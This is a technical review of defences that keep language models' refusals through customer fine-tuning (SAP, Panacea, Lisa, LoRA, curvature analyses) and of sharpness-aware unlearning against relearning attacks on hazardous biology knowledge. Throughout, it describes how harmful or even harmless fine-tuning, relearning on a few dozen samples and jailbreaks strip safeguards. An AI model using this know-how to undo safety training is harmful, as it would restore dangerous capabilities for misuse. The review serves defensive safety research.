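After fine-tuning on clean Alpaca data, the average harmful score over three 7-billion-parameter models was 23.1 with SAP and 37.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. The models had scored 32.5 before fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning on this harmless data raised the score by only about 5 points. Most of SAP's 14-point reduction therefore comes from making the models safer than they were originally. SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data, scored 26.2, and Lisa scored 25.9, so SAP's advantage over these simpler methods is about 3 points.

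SAP's advantage over Lisa was larger when the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. On Llama-2, the average score across harmful-data shares of 5, 15 and 25% was 27.6 with SAP, 30.6 with SafeInstr, 36.5 with Lisa and 42.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Using SAP and Lisa together lowered the score to 23.5. SAP needed only 50 pairs of safe and harmful answers, and three random samples of 50 gave nearly the same results.

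### Correcting the finished model

A provider could instead repair the model after the customer's fine-tuning has damaged its safety. Wang and colleagues first tried adding random noise to the fine-tuned model's weights. Enough noise brought the harmful score back down, but it also ruined the model's performance, with accuracy on GSM8K falling to 0.7% at the highest noise level.

Their method, Panacea, replaces the noise with a targeted change. During fine-tuning it looks for weights w and a perturbation ε that maximise

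λ [ h(w + ε) − h(w) ] − g(w), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where h is the harmful loss and g is the loss on the customer's data. The best ε to first order is a step of length ρ straight up the harmful loss, as in SAM. Panacea keeps the latest ε and adds it to the weights when training ends.

The bracket is then approximately ρ‖∇h‖. Booster penalises this quantity, while Panacea rewards it because one step by the provider raises the harmful loss more where the slope is steep. The two aims are compatible because Panacea takes its step when no further training is due. The harmful loss therefore doesn't need to be flat for the final model to be safe, if the provider makes the last change to the weights.

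On GSM8K, averaged over datasets with 0 to 20% harmful data, Panacea lowered the harmful score from 40.3 to 19.1 and raised accuracy slightly, from 15.8% to 16.2%. The harmful score fell less on some other tasks. With 10% harmful data, it dropped from 54.3 to 44.5 on AGNEWS and from 23.1 to 18.7 on AlpacaEval. Nearly all the benefit came from the final step. Without it, the harmful score on GSM8K was 44.3, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Cutting λ to a tenth of its default raised the harmful score only from 20.1 to 22.5, so training for a steeper slope seems to add little.

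The size of the final step sets the trade-off between safety and accuracy:

| Size of the step, relative to the default | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.9 | 17.8 |
| 1 | 20.1 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A provider can therefore adjust the strength after training and test the result without rerunning the job. Panacea still depends on harmful examples that resemble the attacker's. When the attack used data from another source, Panacea reduced the harmful score from 74.6 to 11.7 with 5% harmful data, but only from 84.8 to 41.7 with 10%.

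*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the harmful-loss landscape keeps its shape after fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning moves the model to a different point on much the same landscape, which would help explain why a single step that increases the harmful loss can restore refusals. A provider could then also use what it knows about the original model's curvature to choose a correction that preserves performance on the customer's task.

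### What the protection costs

The table compares each defence with ordinary fine-tuning in the same study. The studies used different hardware, tasks and attacks, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

| Defence | What the provider needs | Extra computation per job | Effect on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody, Nguyen and colleagues | Its own alignment stage | 0.46 hours instead of 0.26 | GSM8K accuracy 15.1% instead of 10.9% |
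| Lisa, Huang and colleagues | Refusal examples | 8% more time | SST2 accuracy 94.8% instead of 95.3% |
| AsFT, Yang and colleagues | Weights from before alignment | A penalty on the weights, with no extra data | Average accuracy 65.6% instead of 63.1% |
| SAP, Wu and colleagues | Pairs of safe and harmful answers | About 2.5 times the time per step | Similarity to reference answers unchanged |
| Panacea, Wang and colleagues | Harmful answers | 0.25 hours more | GSM8K accuracy 16.2% instead of 15.8% |

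Time added to every fine-tuning job soon exceeds time added once during alignment. Antibody's alignment stage takes 4.8 hours longer than ordinary alignment, and its second stage adds 0.2 hours to each job, so beyond 24 jobs the second stage has added more time in total. SAP has the largest overhead, although Wu and colleagues found that five epochs with SAP gave better results than 15 epochs with other methods in about the same time.

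Customers seem to lose little accuracy on average, but some losses don't show up in the averages. Antibody's gain on GSM8K comes from its alignment stage, and its weighting alone lowered accuracy by 2 points. Panacea reduced accuracy on clean GSM8K data from 16.4% to 15.0%, so a defense against harmful uploads can lower accuracy even for customers whose data is harmless.

Most of these defences also need a well-aligned model to start from. Antibody's weights work only if the model already tends to refuse harmful prompts, and the usefulness of AsFT's alignment direction depends on the alignment that produced it. Lisa's rehearsal did not make up for missing alignment when Yang and colleagues started from an unaligned version of Llama-2. After fine-tuning on clean data, the harmful score was 26.4, compared with 2.4 when they started from an aligned version.

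These methods don't constrain anyone who has the weights, including customers who are allowed to download their fine-tuned models. They can leave out the reweighting, the penalty or the probe, and can fine-tune a corrected model again. Wu and colleagues tested SAP against an attacker who fine-tunes the released model on harmful data. The difference from an ordinarily fine-tuned model was clear in the first eight steps, but was only about 5 points after 100 steps. SAP did far better against an attacker who reversed its update rule while training on Alpaca, but an attacker with the weights doesn't have to use that method.

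## Does a flatter model keep its refusals under harmless fine-tuning?

Booster and Antibody make harmful examples harder to learn from. When a customer's data contains no harmful examples, refusals survive only if the alignment loss stays low as the weights move. Researchers in continual learning, who train one network on a series of tasks, have long argued that flat minima help the network stay good at the earlier ones.

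### The forgetting inequality

Let L be the loss on the old task (here, the alignment loss), and suppose training on that task ended at a minimum θ. Later training moves the weights by Δ. Expanding the loss around θ gives

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ∇L(θ)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian at θ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so only the second term remains. The curvature along Δ cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of H, λ_max, and therefore

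forgetting ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δ‖²

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) gives the argument in this form. Halving the largest curvature halves the bound, while halving the distance cuts it to a quarter.

The bound is tight only if the weights move along the sharpest direction. In the two-weight example, a move along y raises the loss by only a hundredth of the bound. In a large network, a displacement unrelated to the old task is almost perpendicular to the sharpest direction, so the bound is usually loose and the other eigenvalues matter more. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore use λ_max as shorthand for the whole spectrum. They also stress that the later training controls how far the weights move, so a flat minimum alone does not guarantee low forgetting.

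### Flat minima and retained skills

The experiments used small networks that classified handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled or the images rotated differently for each task. A "stable" training regime combined dropout (switching off random units during training), small batches, and a large learning rate that decayed over time, all of which earlier work had linked to wide minima. A "plastic" regime left these techniques out. On shuffled digits, the forgetting score for the first task after training on the second was 19.4 when both tasks used the plastic regime. It was 12.5 when only the second task used the stable regime, 4.8 when only the first did, and 1.6 when both did.

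How the network learned the first task therefore mattered most, as the inequality suggests. But networks trained in the stable regime had smaller eigenvalues and also moved less between tasks, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of flatness. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a follow-up in which pretrained networks forgot less than randomly initialised ones, and attributes this to pretrained networks tending to find flat minima.

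Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*. They trained Llama2-7B on Alpaca and then on a second dataset. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 40.5% to 33.5% or 23.3%, depending on the second dataset, and the model that lost more accuracy had the sharper landscape. But their curvature measure rose by less than 2% while accuracy fell by 17 points. They also measured curvature after the second round of training, whereas the inequality concerns curvature before it.

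They then used SAM for the second round. The average score across several benchmarks was 51.9 before that round. After training on a reasoning dataset, it was 45.2 with AdamW and 52.2 with SAM. On a mathematics dataset, SAM recovered only about half of the drop in score. AdamW had made two passes over the data to match SAM's compute, but a single pass gave almost the same scores, so the extra pass does not explain the difference. However, SAM was flattening the loss on the new data, while the inequality concerns the loss on the old data. It is hard to say why SAM helped without knowing how far each model's weights moved.

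Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, flattening the old loss before the new training began. They pretrained small language models with SAM or AdamW and compared forgetting at equal loss on the new data. Training a 60-million-parameter model on code raised its pretraining loss by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM and by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW. In a billion-parameter model, using SAM only in a late phase of pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after training on mathematics and by 35% after training on instructions, but did not help after training on music data.

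Watts and colleagues also calculated ½ΔᵀHΔ for the actual weight changes from fine-tuning. This usually exceeded the real increase in loss, so it worked as a rough upper bound, though a looser one at higher fine-tuning learning rates. SAM models had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction, and Watts and colleagues attribute the models' advantage to that rather than to smaller weight changes. The argument therefore holds up fairly well for ordinary skills.

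### From skills to refusals

These results are only indirect evidence about refusals. Watts and colleagues flattened the loss on general text. The alignment loss has a different Hessian, so it can be steep in directions where the general-text loss is flat.

Refusals can also disappear after a very small increase in loss. Suppose a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.99. If the loss on that token rises by 0.7, the probability falls to about 0.49, and the model will often comply. Averaged over a 50-token refusal, that rise is only 0.014, about a seventh of the forgetting that counted as low in the code experiment. The inequality bounds this average but does not bound the attack success rate.

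Direct comparisons suggest that refusals are more fragile than skills. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to a model's weights and found that the model became unsafe at noise levels where its ability to follow instructions was declining only slowly. The loss surface around Llama-2-7B-Chat was also narrower and steeper for harmful prompts than for benign ones.

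### Learning rate, data and distance

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the reported safety loss comes from poor optimiser settings. With common settings, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, gave an attack success rate of 16.0%. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation (adding up gradients from several batches before each update) reduced it to 4.6%, without lowering the score for following instructions. On Alpaca the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%. For these figures, any answer containing a refusal phrase counted as safe. The improvement was smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise harmful requests, where a language model judged the answers and the rate fell from 57.5% to 48.9%.

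Gentler settings mainly shorten Δ in the inequality. Kim and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose with the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights. Averaging the two sets of weights equally, which halves that distance, reduced the rate to a few percent. LoRA, which they describe as constraining the size of the update, reduced it to 3.7% on Dolly.

Their own method keeps a moving average of the weights during training:

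average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

It reduced attack success to 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca. The formula does not obviously explain this result. With the recommended setting of η = 0.25, the average trails the current weights by about a third of a step, so the averaged and current models should be almost identical. If training instead restarts from the average after each step, the formula amounts to lowering the learning rate by a quarter. A gain this large suggests the implementation pulls the weights back towards the original model more strongly than the formula implies.

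The choice of fine-tuning data matters as well as distance. Training on ORCA, another instruction dataset, left the attack success rate at 0.2% or less. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 Dolly examples chosen in different ways. Attack success rose from 3.2% to 15.1% with the examples that had the largest gradients, to 9.8% with random examples, and to 4.9% with examples close to the median gradient. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, which differ sharply from the long answers an aligned model tends to give. Bach and colleagues suspect that training on them pulls the model back towards its behaviour before alignment.

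Distance in the weights may also be the wrong measure. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the loss of earlier skills depends on how far fine-tuning shifts the model's output distribution on the new task. Rescaling the weights does not affect this measure, and two weight updates of equal size can change the outputs by very different amounts.

### A flatter model that still loses its refusals

Guo and colleagues measured safety curvature directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which produced four models with an attack success rate of 0%. They then fine-tuned all the weights of these models on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The attack success rate rose to 85.7% for the Llama model trained on 256 refusal examples and 59.6% for the one trained on about 10,000. The two Qwen models reached 72.4% and 67.5%. A Llama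 model aligned by preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reached 67.0%.

The fine-tuning took only 25 steps, with five passes over the data in batches of 20. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced the damage in most cases, but attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time.

Guo and colleagues measured curvature using 100 harmful prompts and their refusals. For each weight matrix, they computed the gradient g of the refusal's log-probability, averaged g gᵀ over the prompts, and used the largest eigenvalue as the matrix's sharpness. Before the extra refusal training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Safety therefore seems to depend more heavily on a few directions than answering science questions does.

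The extra training lowered the top safety eigenvalue roughly a hundredfold in most layers. If the curvature along the fine-tuning direction fell as much, the inequality would allow the model to move ten times as far for the same increase in loss. The benefit after fine-tuning was modest at best. The eigenvalue measurements appear to come from the Llama model with 10,000 refusals, which had an attack success rate of 59.6% after fine-tuning, against 75.4% for the original Llama model after the same fine-tuning. The Qwen model with 10,000 refusals ended slightly worse than the original, at 67.5% against 63.6%.

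Fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples also changed the curvature. The top safety eigenvalue of the last layer's feed-forward output matrix rose 11.2 times, while many middle layers became flatter still. When Guo and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model trained on science questions, the corresponding eigenvalue rose only 1.2 times. Accuracy on those questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, much less than refusals did.

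The collapse was probably so large partly because of the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which Kim and colleagues had already found to damage safety early in training. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, also fell from 66.5% to 52.5% in the Llama model with 256 refusals. Bach and colleagues used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the original Llama model and measured 9.8% attack success after 3,000 random Dolly examples, while Guo and colleagues measured 66.9% after 100. The gap is large, but the two groups used different test prompts, so the figures are not directly comparable.

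### Curvature or a better fit?

Guo and colleagues calculated the empirical Fisher, which uses a fixed target answer for each prompt where the true Fisher information matrix uses the model's own answers. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) stresses that the two matrices are not equal. They should converge if the model fits its data well, but *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) argues that this convergence requires strong assumptions that practical models are unlikely to meet.

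The difference between the empirical and true Fisher matters here because the empirical version depends directly on how likely the refusal is. If a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, and a single weight shifts the log-odds between the two, the empirical Fisher for the refusal is (1 − p)² and the true Fisher is p(1 − p).

| Probability of refusal | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher |
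|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.99 lowers the empirical value almost ten-thousandfold, although the true value is the same at both probabilities. If fine-tuning then reduces the probability to 0.90, the empirical value rises a hundredfold and the true value only about ninefold. So the hundredfold drop after alignment may partly reflect a better fit to the refusals, and the later rise may partly result from losing them. The test prompts came from the refusal training set, which the model would fit most closely.

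The last layer became sharper while many middle layers became flatter. A change in fit alone would move the curvature of every layer in the same direction, so something specific to the last layer also changed. Repeating the measurement with answers sampled from the model would show how much of the hundredfold drop is real.

### Refusals that survive inside the model

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal response to harmful requests largely intact but disrupts the final steps that turn it into a refusal. They decoded the activations after each layer as if they were the final output and compared the scores of typical refusal and compliance words. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

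They then used activation patching to test cause and effect. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same harmful prompt, copied the activation after one layer of the aligned model into the fine-tuned model, and ran the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. They measured how far this moved the gap between refusal and compliance scores towards the aligned model's value. Patching after the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference. Copying in the opposite direction made the aligned model favour compliance.

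The 96.9% effect is weak evidence about where in the network the damage occurred, because a large effect at the last layer was nearly inevitable. Only a normalisation and the output matrix follow that layer, so copying its activation copies almost everything that determines the next token. The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative. Even with an activation copied from the aligned model halfway through the network, the fine-tuned model's later layers did not fully restore the refusal, which supports the claim that those layers had changed in an important way.

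Safety was also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, it took 50. Starting each answer with an apology, with no further training, lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. An apology makes a refusal likely in most chat models, so this result is weak evidence on its own, but together with the rapid retraining it suggests that much of the original safety training survived. However, restoring refusals after 5,000 harmless examples lowered accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions by 11 to 13 points in the models with 10,000 refusals.

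### LoRA and flatter fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues tried to limit the damage during the customer's training by using LoRA or by applying adaptive SAM (ASAM) to the customer's task loss. The table gives attack success rates in percent after training on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Model and extra refusals | All weights, 100 | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 100 | ASAM, 5,000 |
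|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 63.3 | 68.5 |
| Llama, 256 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 | 77.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen, none | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 32.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen, 256 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 34.2 |

LoRA protected better than ASAM in every comparison, but attack success rates with LoRA still rose with more data in all six models. ASAM reduced Qwen's attack success rates by 31 to 54 points at 100 examples, and by much less at 5,000. On Llama, the reduction never exceeded about 18 points, and with 10,000 extra refusals it was about the same at both data sizes.

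Guo and colleagues attribute the early protection to less sharpening near the output, but a smaller or less damaging update would also explain it. After 100 examples, the Llama model with 10,000 refusals had an MMLU accuracy of 47.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 53.2% with ASAM and 65.3% with LoRA, so the methods that preserved refusals better also preserved general knowledge better. ASAM used batches half the size of those in ordinary fine-tuning and so took twice as many steps, which may make it look somewhat weaker here than it would in an equal comparison.

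### Growing distance and changing curvature

In the inequality, the bound grows with the square of the distance the model moves, so a fixed gain in flatness would give less protection as training continues. If a method cuts the relevant curvature to a quarter, the model can move only twice as far before the bound returns to its old value. In ordinary fine-tuning, going from 100 to 5,000 examples increases the number of steps from 25 to 1,250. If every step had the same length and direction, the distance would grow fiftyfold and the bound 2,500-fold. If the steps were random, the distance would grow about sevenfold and the bound fiftyfold. Real training lies between these cases and often slows down towards the end, but the model is still likely to move far enough to cancel a modest gain in flatness.

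The inequality also uses the curvature at the starting weights and assumes that it stays roughly constant along the way. The exact increase from a minimum is

∫₀¹ (1 − s) ΔᵀH(θ + sΔ)Δ ds

where s runs from 0 at the start of the move to 1 at the end. With a constant H, this gives ½ΔᵀHΔ. If the curvature along the path instead rises steadily to 11.2 times its starting value, the loss increases 4.4 times as much as the inequality predicts. A model can therefore look very flat before fine-tuning and still lose its refusals within a distance that seemed safe.

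For the skills that Watts and colleagues studied, the starting curvature usually overestimated the damage. For refusals, the sharpening of the last layer suggests that the starting curvature underestimates the damage, though the empirical Fisher may exaggerate this sharpening. Springer and colleagues go further and argue that curvature can steer training towards the weights that safety depends on.

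*LoX* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence because it examines the direction in which fine-tuning moves the model. The method pushes an aligned model further along a direction associated with safety. On a map of attack success rates for nearby weights, the ordinary aligned model sat in a narrow valley, and harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca or GSM8K could move it out of that valley. The adjusted model sat in a broad, flat region with a similarly low attack success rate, and it stayed safe when the same fine-tuning moved it in the same direction. The adjustment also moved the model further from the edge of the safe region, which may have protected it as much as the flatness did.

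## How does sharpness-aware unlearning resist relearning?

A relearning attack is more predictable than harmless fine-tuning because the attacker wants to make the model likely to produce the removed text again, which roughly reverses unlearning. Fan and colleagues designed their unlearning method to withstand this reversal.

### Forgetting with negative preference optimisation

Sharpness-aware unlearning starts from the usual objective, forget loss + λ × retain loss. The simplest forget loss is log p(y | x; θ), the ordinary training loss with its sign flipped. This loss has no minimum because training can always make the unwanted text less likely, and continuing to do so can wreck the model.

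Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a brake on this. Sijia Liu's talk *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes it as direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with the forget data as the worse answers and no better ones. Let r be the probability that the current model gives a forget example, divided by the probability the original model gave it. Dropping the better answer from the preference loss leaves

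forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant, often 0.1. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient for one example is

W ∇log p(y | x; θ), with W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and W are both 1, so NPO pushes as hard as the flipped training loss. W then falls as the loss on a passage rises. If the loss on a 100-token passage has risen by an average of 0.2 per token, log r is −20 and W is 0.24. At an average rise of 0.5 per token, W is 0.013, so NPO has almost stopped pushing on that passage.

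### Relearning as an adversary

Suppose unlearning ends at weights θ_u. The attacker then looks for a weight change δ that solves

min over δ of relearning loss(θ_u + δ)

on a small part of the forget data. A defender who anticipates this wants weights at which the forget loss stays low even after the attacker's best δ. As it stands, this is a problem inside a problem, since each candidate θ has its own best attack.

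Fan and colleagues simplify it by assuming that the relearning loss is the negative of the forget loss, and that δ is no longer than ρ. Minimising a negative is the same as maximising, so the attacker now looks for the δ that raises the forget loss most. Putting this attacker inside the unlearning objective gives

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ + δ) + λ × retain loss(θ) ]

The first term applies SAM's objective to the forget loss. The retain loss stays outside the maximum because the attacker is not trying to damage the model's other abilities.

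Each update with SAM requires two gradients of the forget loss and one gradient of the retain loss at the unperturbed weights. Plain NPO requires one of each, so with equal batch sizes SAM adds about 50% more computation.

### How real relearning differs

An attacker would normally minimise the ordinary loss, −log p, on the removed text. For a single example, the gradient of this loss points opposite to NPO's, so SAM's simulated step goes in the attacker's direction. The gradients differ in size because only NPO's includes the factor W. After the ordinary loss on a passage has risen by 0.5 per token, the NPO loss is only 1.3% as steep as the attacker's.

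To first order, SAM penalises ρW‖∇log p‖ on such an example. Training can shrink this penalty without reducing ‖∇log p‖, the slope that the attacker will use, because making the passage even less likely lowers W. A flat forget loss therefore does not guarantee a flat relearning loss. In a batch, W also tilts the simulated attack towards the passages that the model has forgotten least, whereas an attacker's gradient gives well-forgotten passages their full weight.

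Unlike a real attacker, the simulated attacker has access to all the forget data, but a few dozen samples are often enough for relearning in practice. Liu suggests that unlearning can hide knowledge rather than remove it, leaving it recoverable from a small sample. Relearning may not need any forget data. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning image classifiers on retained data alone could raise accuracy on the forgotten images from around 50% to nearly 100%. The min-max problem does not model this kind of attack, so it helps only insofar as a flat region protects against movement in every direction.

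Real attacks also take many steps and have no fixed radius. As with Booster, the loss can fall sharply outside the simulated neighbourhood, and training does not measure it there.

### How a slope penalty involves curvature

SAM's penalty is ρ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the forget loss. Differentiating it gives

∇(ρ‖g‖) = ρ H g / ‖g‖

where H is the Hessian. Fan and colleagues use this product to connect robustness against relearning with the curvature of the forget loss. SAM obtains the product without computing H, because the gradient after the simulated step is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖.

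For the two-weight loss from earlier, L = ½(100x² + y²), the gradient at (0.1, 0.1) is (10, 0.1), which points almost entirely along x. With ρ = 0.01, SAM adds an extra term of about (1, 0.0001). This increases the gradient by 10% along the steep direction and only 0.1% along the shallow one.

In this example the extra push only moves the weights down the steep sides faster. It cannot lead them to a flatter region, because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of a neural network's loss varies, and with the noisy gradients of real training, SAM tends to leave sharp valleys because they incur a larger penalty than wide ones.

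### Four other ways to smooth the forget loss

If smoothness protects the model, other ways of producing smoothness should also work. Fan and colleagues tried four, and Liu's talk gives the formula for each. The approximations in the last column come from expanding each formula for small changes.

| Method | What replaces the forget loss ℓ(θ) | What it penalises, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Random smoothing | The average of ℓ(θ + δ) over Gaussian noise δ with variance σ² | Average curvature: (σ²/2) × the sum of H's eigenvalues |
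| Gradient penalty | ℓ(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖ | Slope, as SAM does to first order |
| Curvature penalty | ℓ(θ) + γ‖∇ℓ(θ + μv) − ∇ℓ(θ)‖ | Curvature along a chosen direction v: γμ‖Hv‖ |
| Weight averaging | Nothing; the method averages the weights from successive training steps | No explicit penalty; the average tends to lie in a flatter region |

Random smoothing is the furthest from a simulated attack, because most random directions barely change the loss. The gradient penalty is closest to SAM. Weight averaging adds almost no overhead during training.

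Fan and colleagues report that all four methods made unlearning more resistant to relearning, and plots in Liu's talk show a smoother forget loss around the resulting models than around the NPO model. Because the methods are so different, their agreement is decent evidence that smoothness helps. The evidence would be stronger if smoothness were all they had in common, but each method also changes the path of unlearning, which could change how thoroughly the model forgets.

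### Results on hazardous biology

In the main test, Fan and colleagues used unlearning to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and then fine-tuned it on a few samples of the removed text. Li and colleagues, who created the WMDP benchmark, found that the model answered 63.7% of the benchmark's biology questions correctly before any unlearning. The floor for unlearning effectiveness is therefore about 0.36, and the practical ceiling is 0.75, the score for guessing. The last two columns give the share of the original improvement over the floor that remained after fine-tuning.

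| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with SAM | Improvement left, NPO | Improvement left, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 samples | 0.57 | 0.70 | 55% | 89% |
| 40 samples | 0.39 | 0.50 | 8% | 37% |
| 60 samples | 0.37 | 0.45 | 3% | 24% |
| 20 samples, three epochs | 0.37 | 0.59 | 3% | 61% |

With 60 samples, the attack restored nearly everything NPO had removed. SAM clearly helped at every size. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, so sampling error on each score is little more than 0.01, but different relearning samples could shift the results further.

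SAM mainly delayed relearning. The first 20 samples lowered the SAM model's score by only 0.04, compared with 0.17 for the NPO model. The next 20 lowered the SAM model's score by 0.20 and the NPO model's by 0.18, so once the SAM model had begun to relearn, it did so just as fast. Interpolation between the measured points puts the NPO model at 0.50 after about 28 samples and at 0.45 after about 33. The SAM model reached those scores after 40 and 60 samples, so the attacker needed 1.4 to 1.8 times as much data.

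The repeated attack, three passes over 20 samples, shows the model as many examples as one pass over 60. If the 60-sample attack made a single pass, the SAM model resisted repeated text much better (0.59) than new text (0.45). The NPO model scored 0.37 in both cases, but it had reached the floor and could not have shown a difference. On that assumption, an attacker would do better with more varied text than by training longer on the same few passages, at least over such short runs.

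Both models began at 0.74, but deeper forgetting could still explain SAM's advantage because 0.74 is almost the highest possible score. A model that has only just lost the ability to pick the right option would score the same as one that gives the removed text a vanishingly small probability. Comparing the two models' losses on the forget data before the attack would show whether SAM had made the removed text less probable than the other method had.

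Fan and colleagues also combined SAM with other unlearning methods on Llama-3 8B, including RMU, the WMDP method that misdirects the model's activations, and gradient difference, which negates the training loss on the forget data and keeps the ordinary loss on the retain data. They report consistent improvements in resistance to relearning, so SAM's benefit does not depend on NPO's loss.

### How large is the simulated attack?

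Fan and colleagues compared radii of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on a separate book-unlearning task. To first order, SAM penalizes the slope of the loss in proportion to the radius, so the largest radius weights the slope a hundred times as heavily as the smallest. A very small radius leaves NPO almost unchanged, while a very large one trains the model to stay unlearned under weight changes that may damage everything else it does.

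Even the larger radii are small compared with the weight changes in real fine-tuning. A change of length 0.01, spread evenly over 7 billion weights, alters each weight by about 10⁻⁷. The first step of AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ changes each trained weight by about 10⁻⁵. If the attacker trains all the weights, that step has a length of roughly 0.8, or eighty times the 0.01 radius. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it is still eight times the radius.

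A relearning attack very likely leaves the neighbourhood that SAM simulates almost at once, although step length alone doesn't determine the effect, because SAM takes its whole small step in the worst direction while AdamW spreads its step over every weight. If so, SAM's benefit at 20 and 40 samples must come from the wider region to which training has steered the model, and the min-max formula gives no guarantee about that region.

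### Books, news and the risk of collapse

The books task comes from MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. MUSE has one part built on the *Harry Potter* novels and another on news articles. It tests whether a model can still recite the removed text or answer questions about it, and whether the model still knows related material that it should keep. Fan and colleagues found that smoothing improved resistance to relearning here too.

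Sharpness-aware unlearning can also make a model less useful. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) tracked how much a model still knew of the books task's retained material during unlearning. With NPO and SAM together, the score dropped to nearly zero after a certain number of steps, as it did with plain gradient ascent on the forget data. The combination also collapsed under a relearning attack in their tests.

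One possible reason is NPO's fading weight, W. SAM computes the forget gradient at weights where a simulated attack has made the removed text more likely, so W is larger there. If the simulated step raises log r from −50 to −40, W rises from 0.013 to 0.036, and training pushes almost three times as hard on a passage that plain NPO would have largely left alone. Whatever the cause, gains in unlearning effectiveness and robustness mean little unless the retained abilities have survived, because a model that can no longer answer anything scores well on forgetting before and after an attack.

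Stopping early or weighting the retain loss more heavily could avoid the collapse. Each adds a setting for the developer to tune, and its safe range may differ between datasets.

### Comparison with TAR

TAR, which trains against simulated 64-step attacks, is the obvious alternative for protecting open weights. One TAR update takes roughly 27 times as much compute as one update of NPO with SAM, assuming equal batch sizes and a safeguard check at every fourth attack step.

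The published results suggest that TAR's computation makes models considerably more robust. On biosecurity questions, TAR kept about 83% of its improvement over the undefended model through attacks that mostly lasted 500 steps, while NPO with SAM kept 24% after an attack using 60 samples. But the TAR tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the SAM tests used Zephyr-7B, and the attacks differed in data and settings. TAR also reduced the model's general knowledge somewhat. A fair comparison would use the same starting model, the same attacks and the same limit on how much ability the model may lose.

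### Smoothing activations as well as weights

Fan and colleagues report that smoothing the weights also helped unlearned models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a safeguard without retraining the model. This is plausible because changes to the weights and changes to the prompt both alter the activations that later layers receive, so a model trained to tolerate changes to its weights may also tolerate some changes to its prompt.

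Yan and colleagues address jailbreaks directly. Their method, PRISM, first trains a small classifier, or probe, on the activations of one layer of the original model, to separate undesired text from harmless text. To make the probe robust, they also train it on shifted activations,

z + ε sign(g)

where z is the original activation, g is the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to z, and ε caps the change in each coordinate. This is the same idea as SAM's worst-case step, applied to activations and with a different measure of size.

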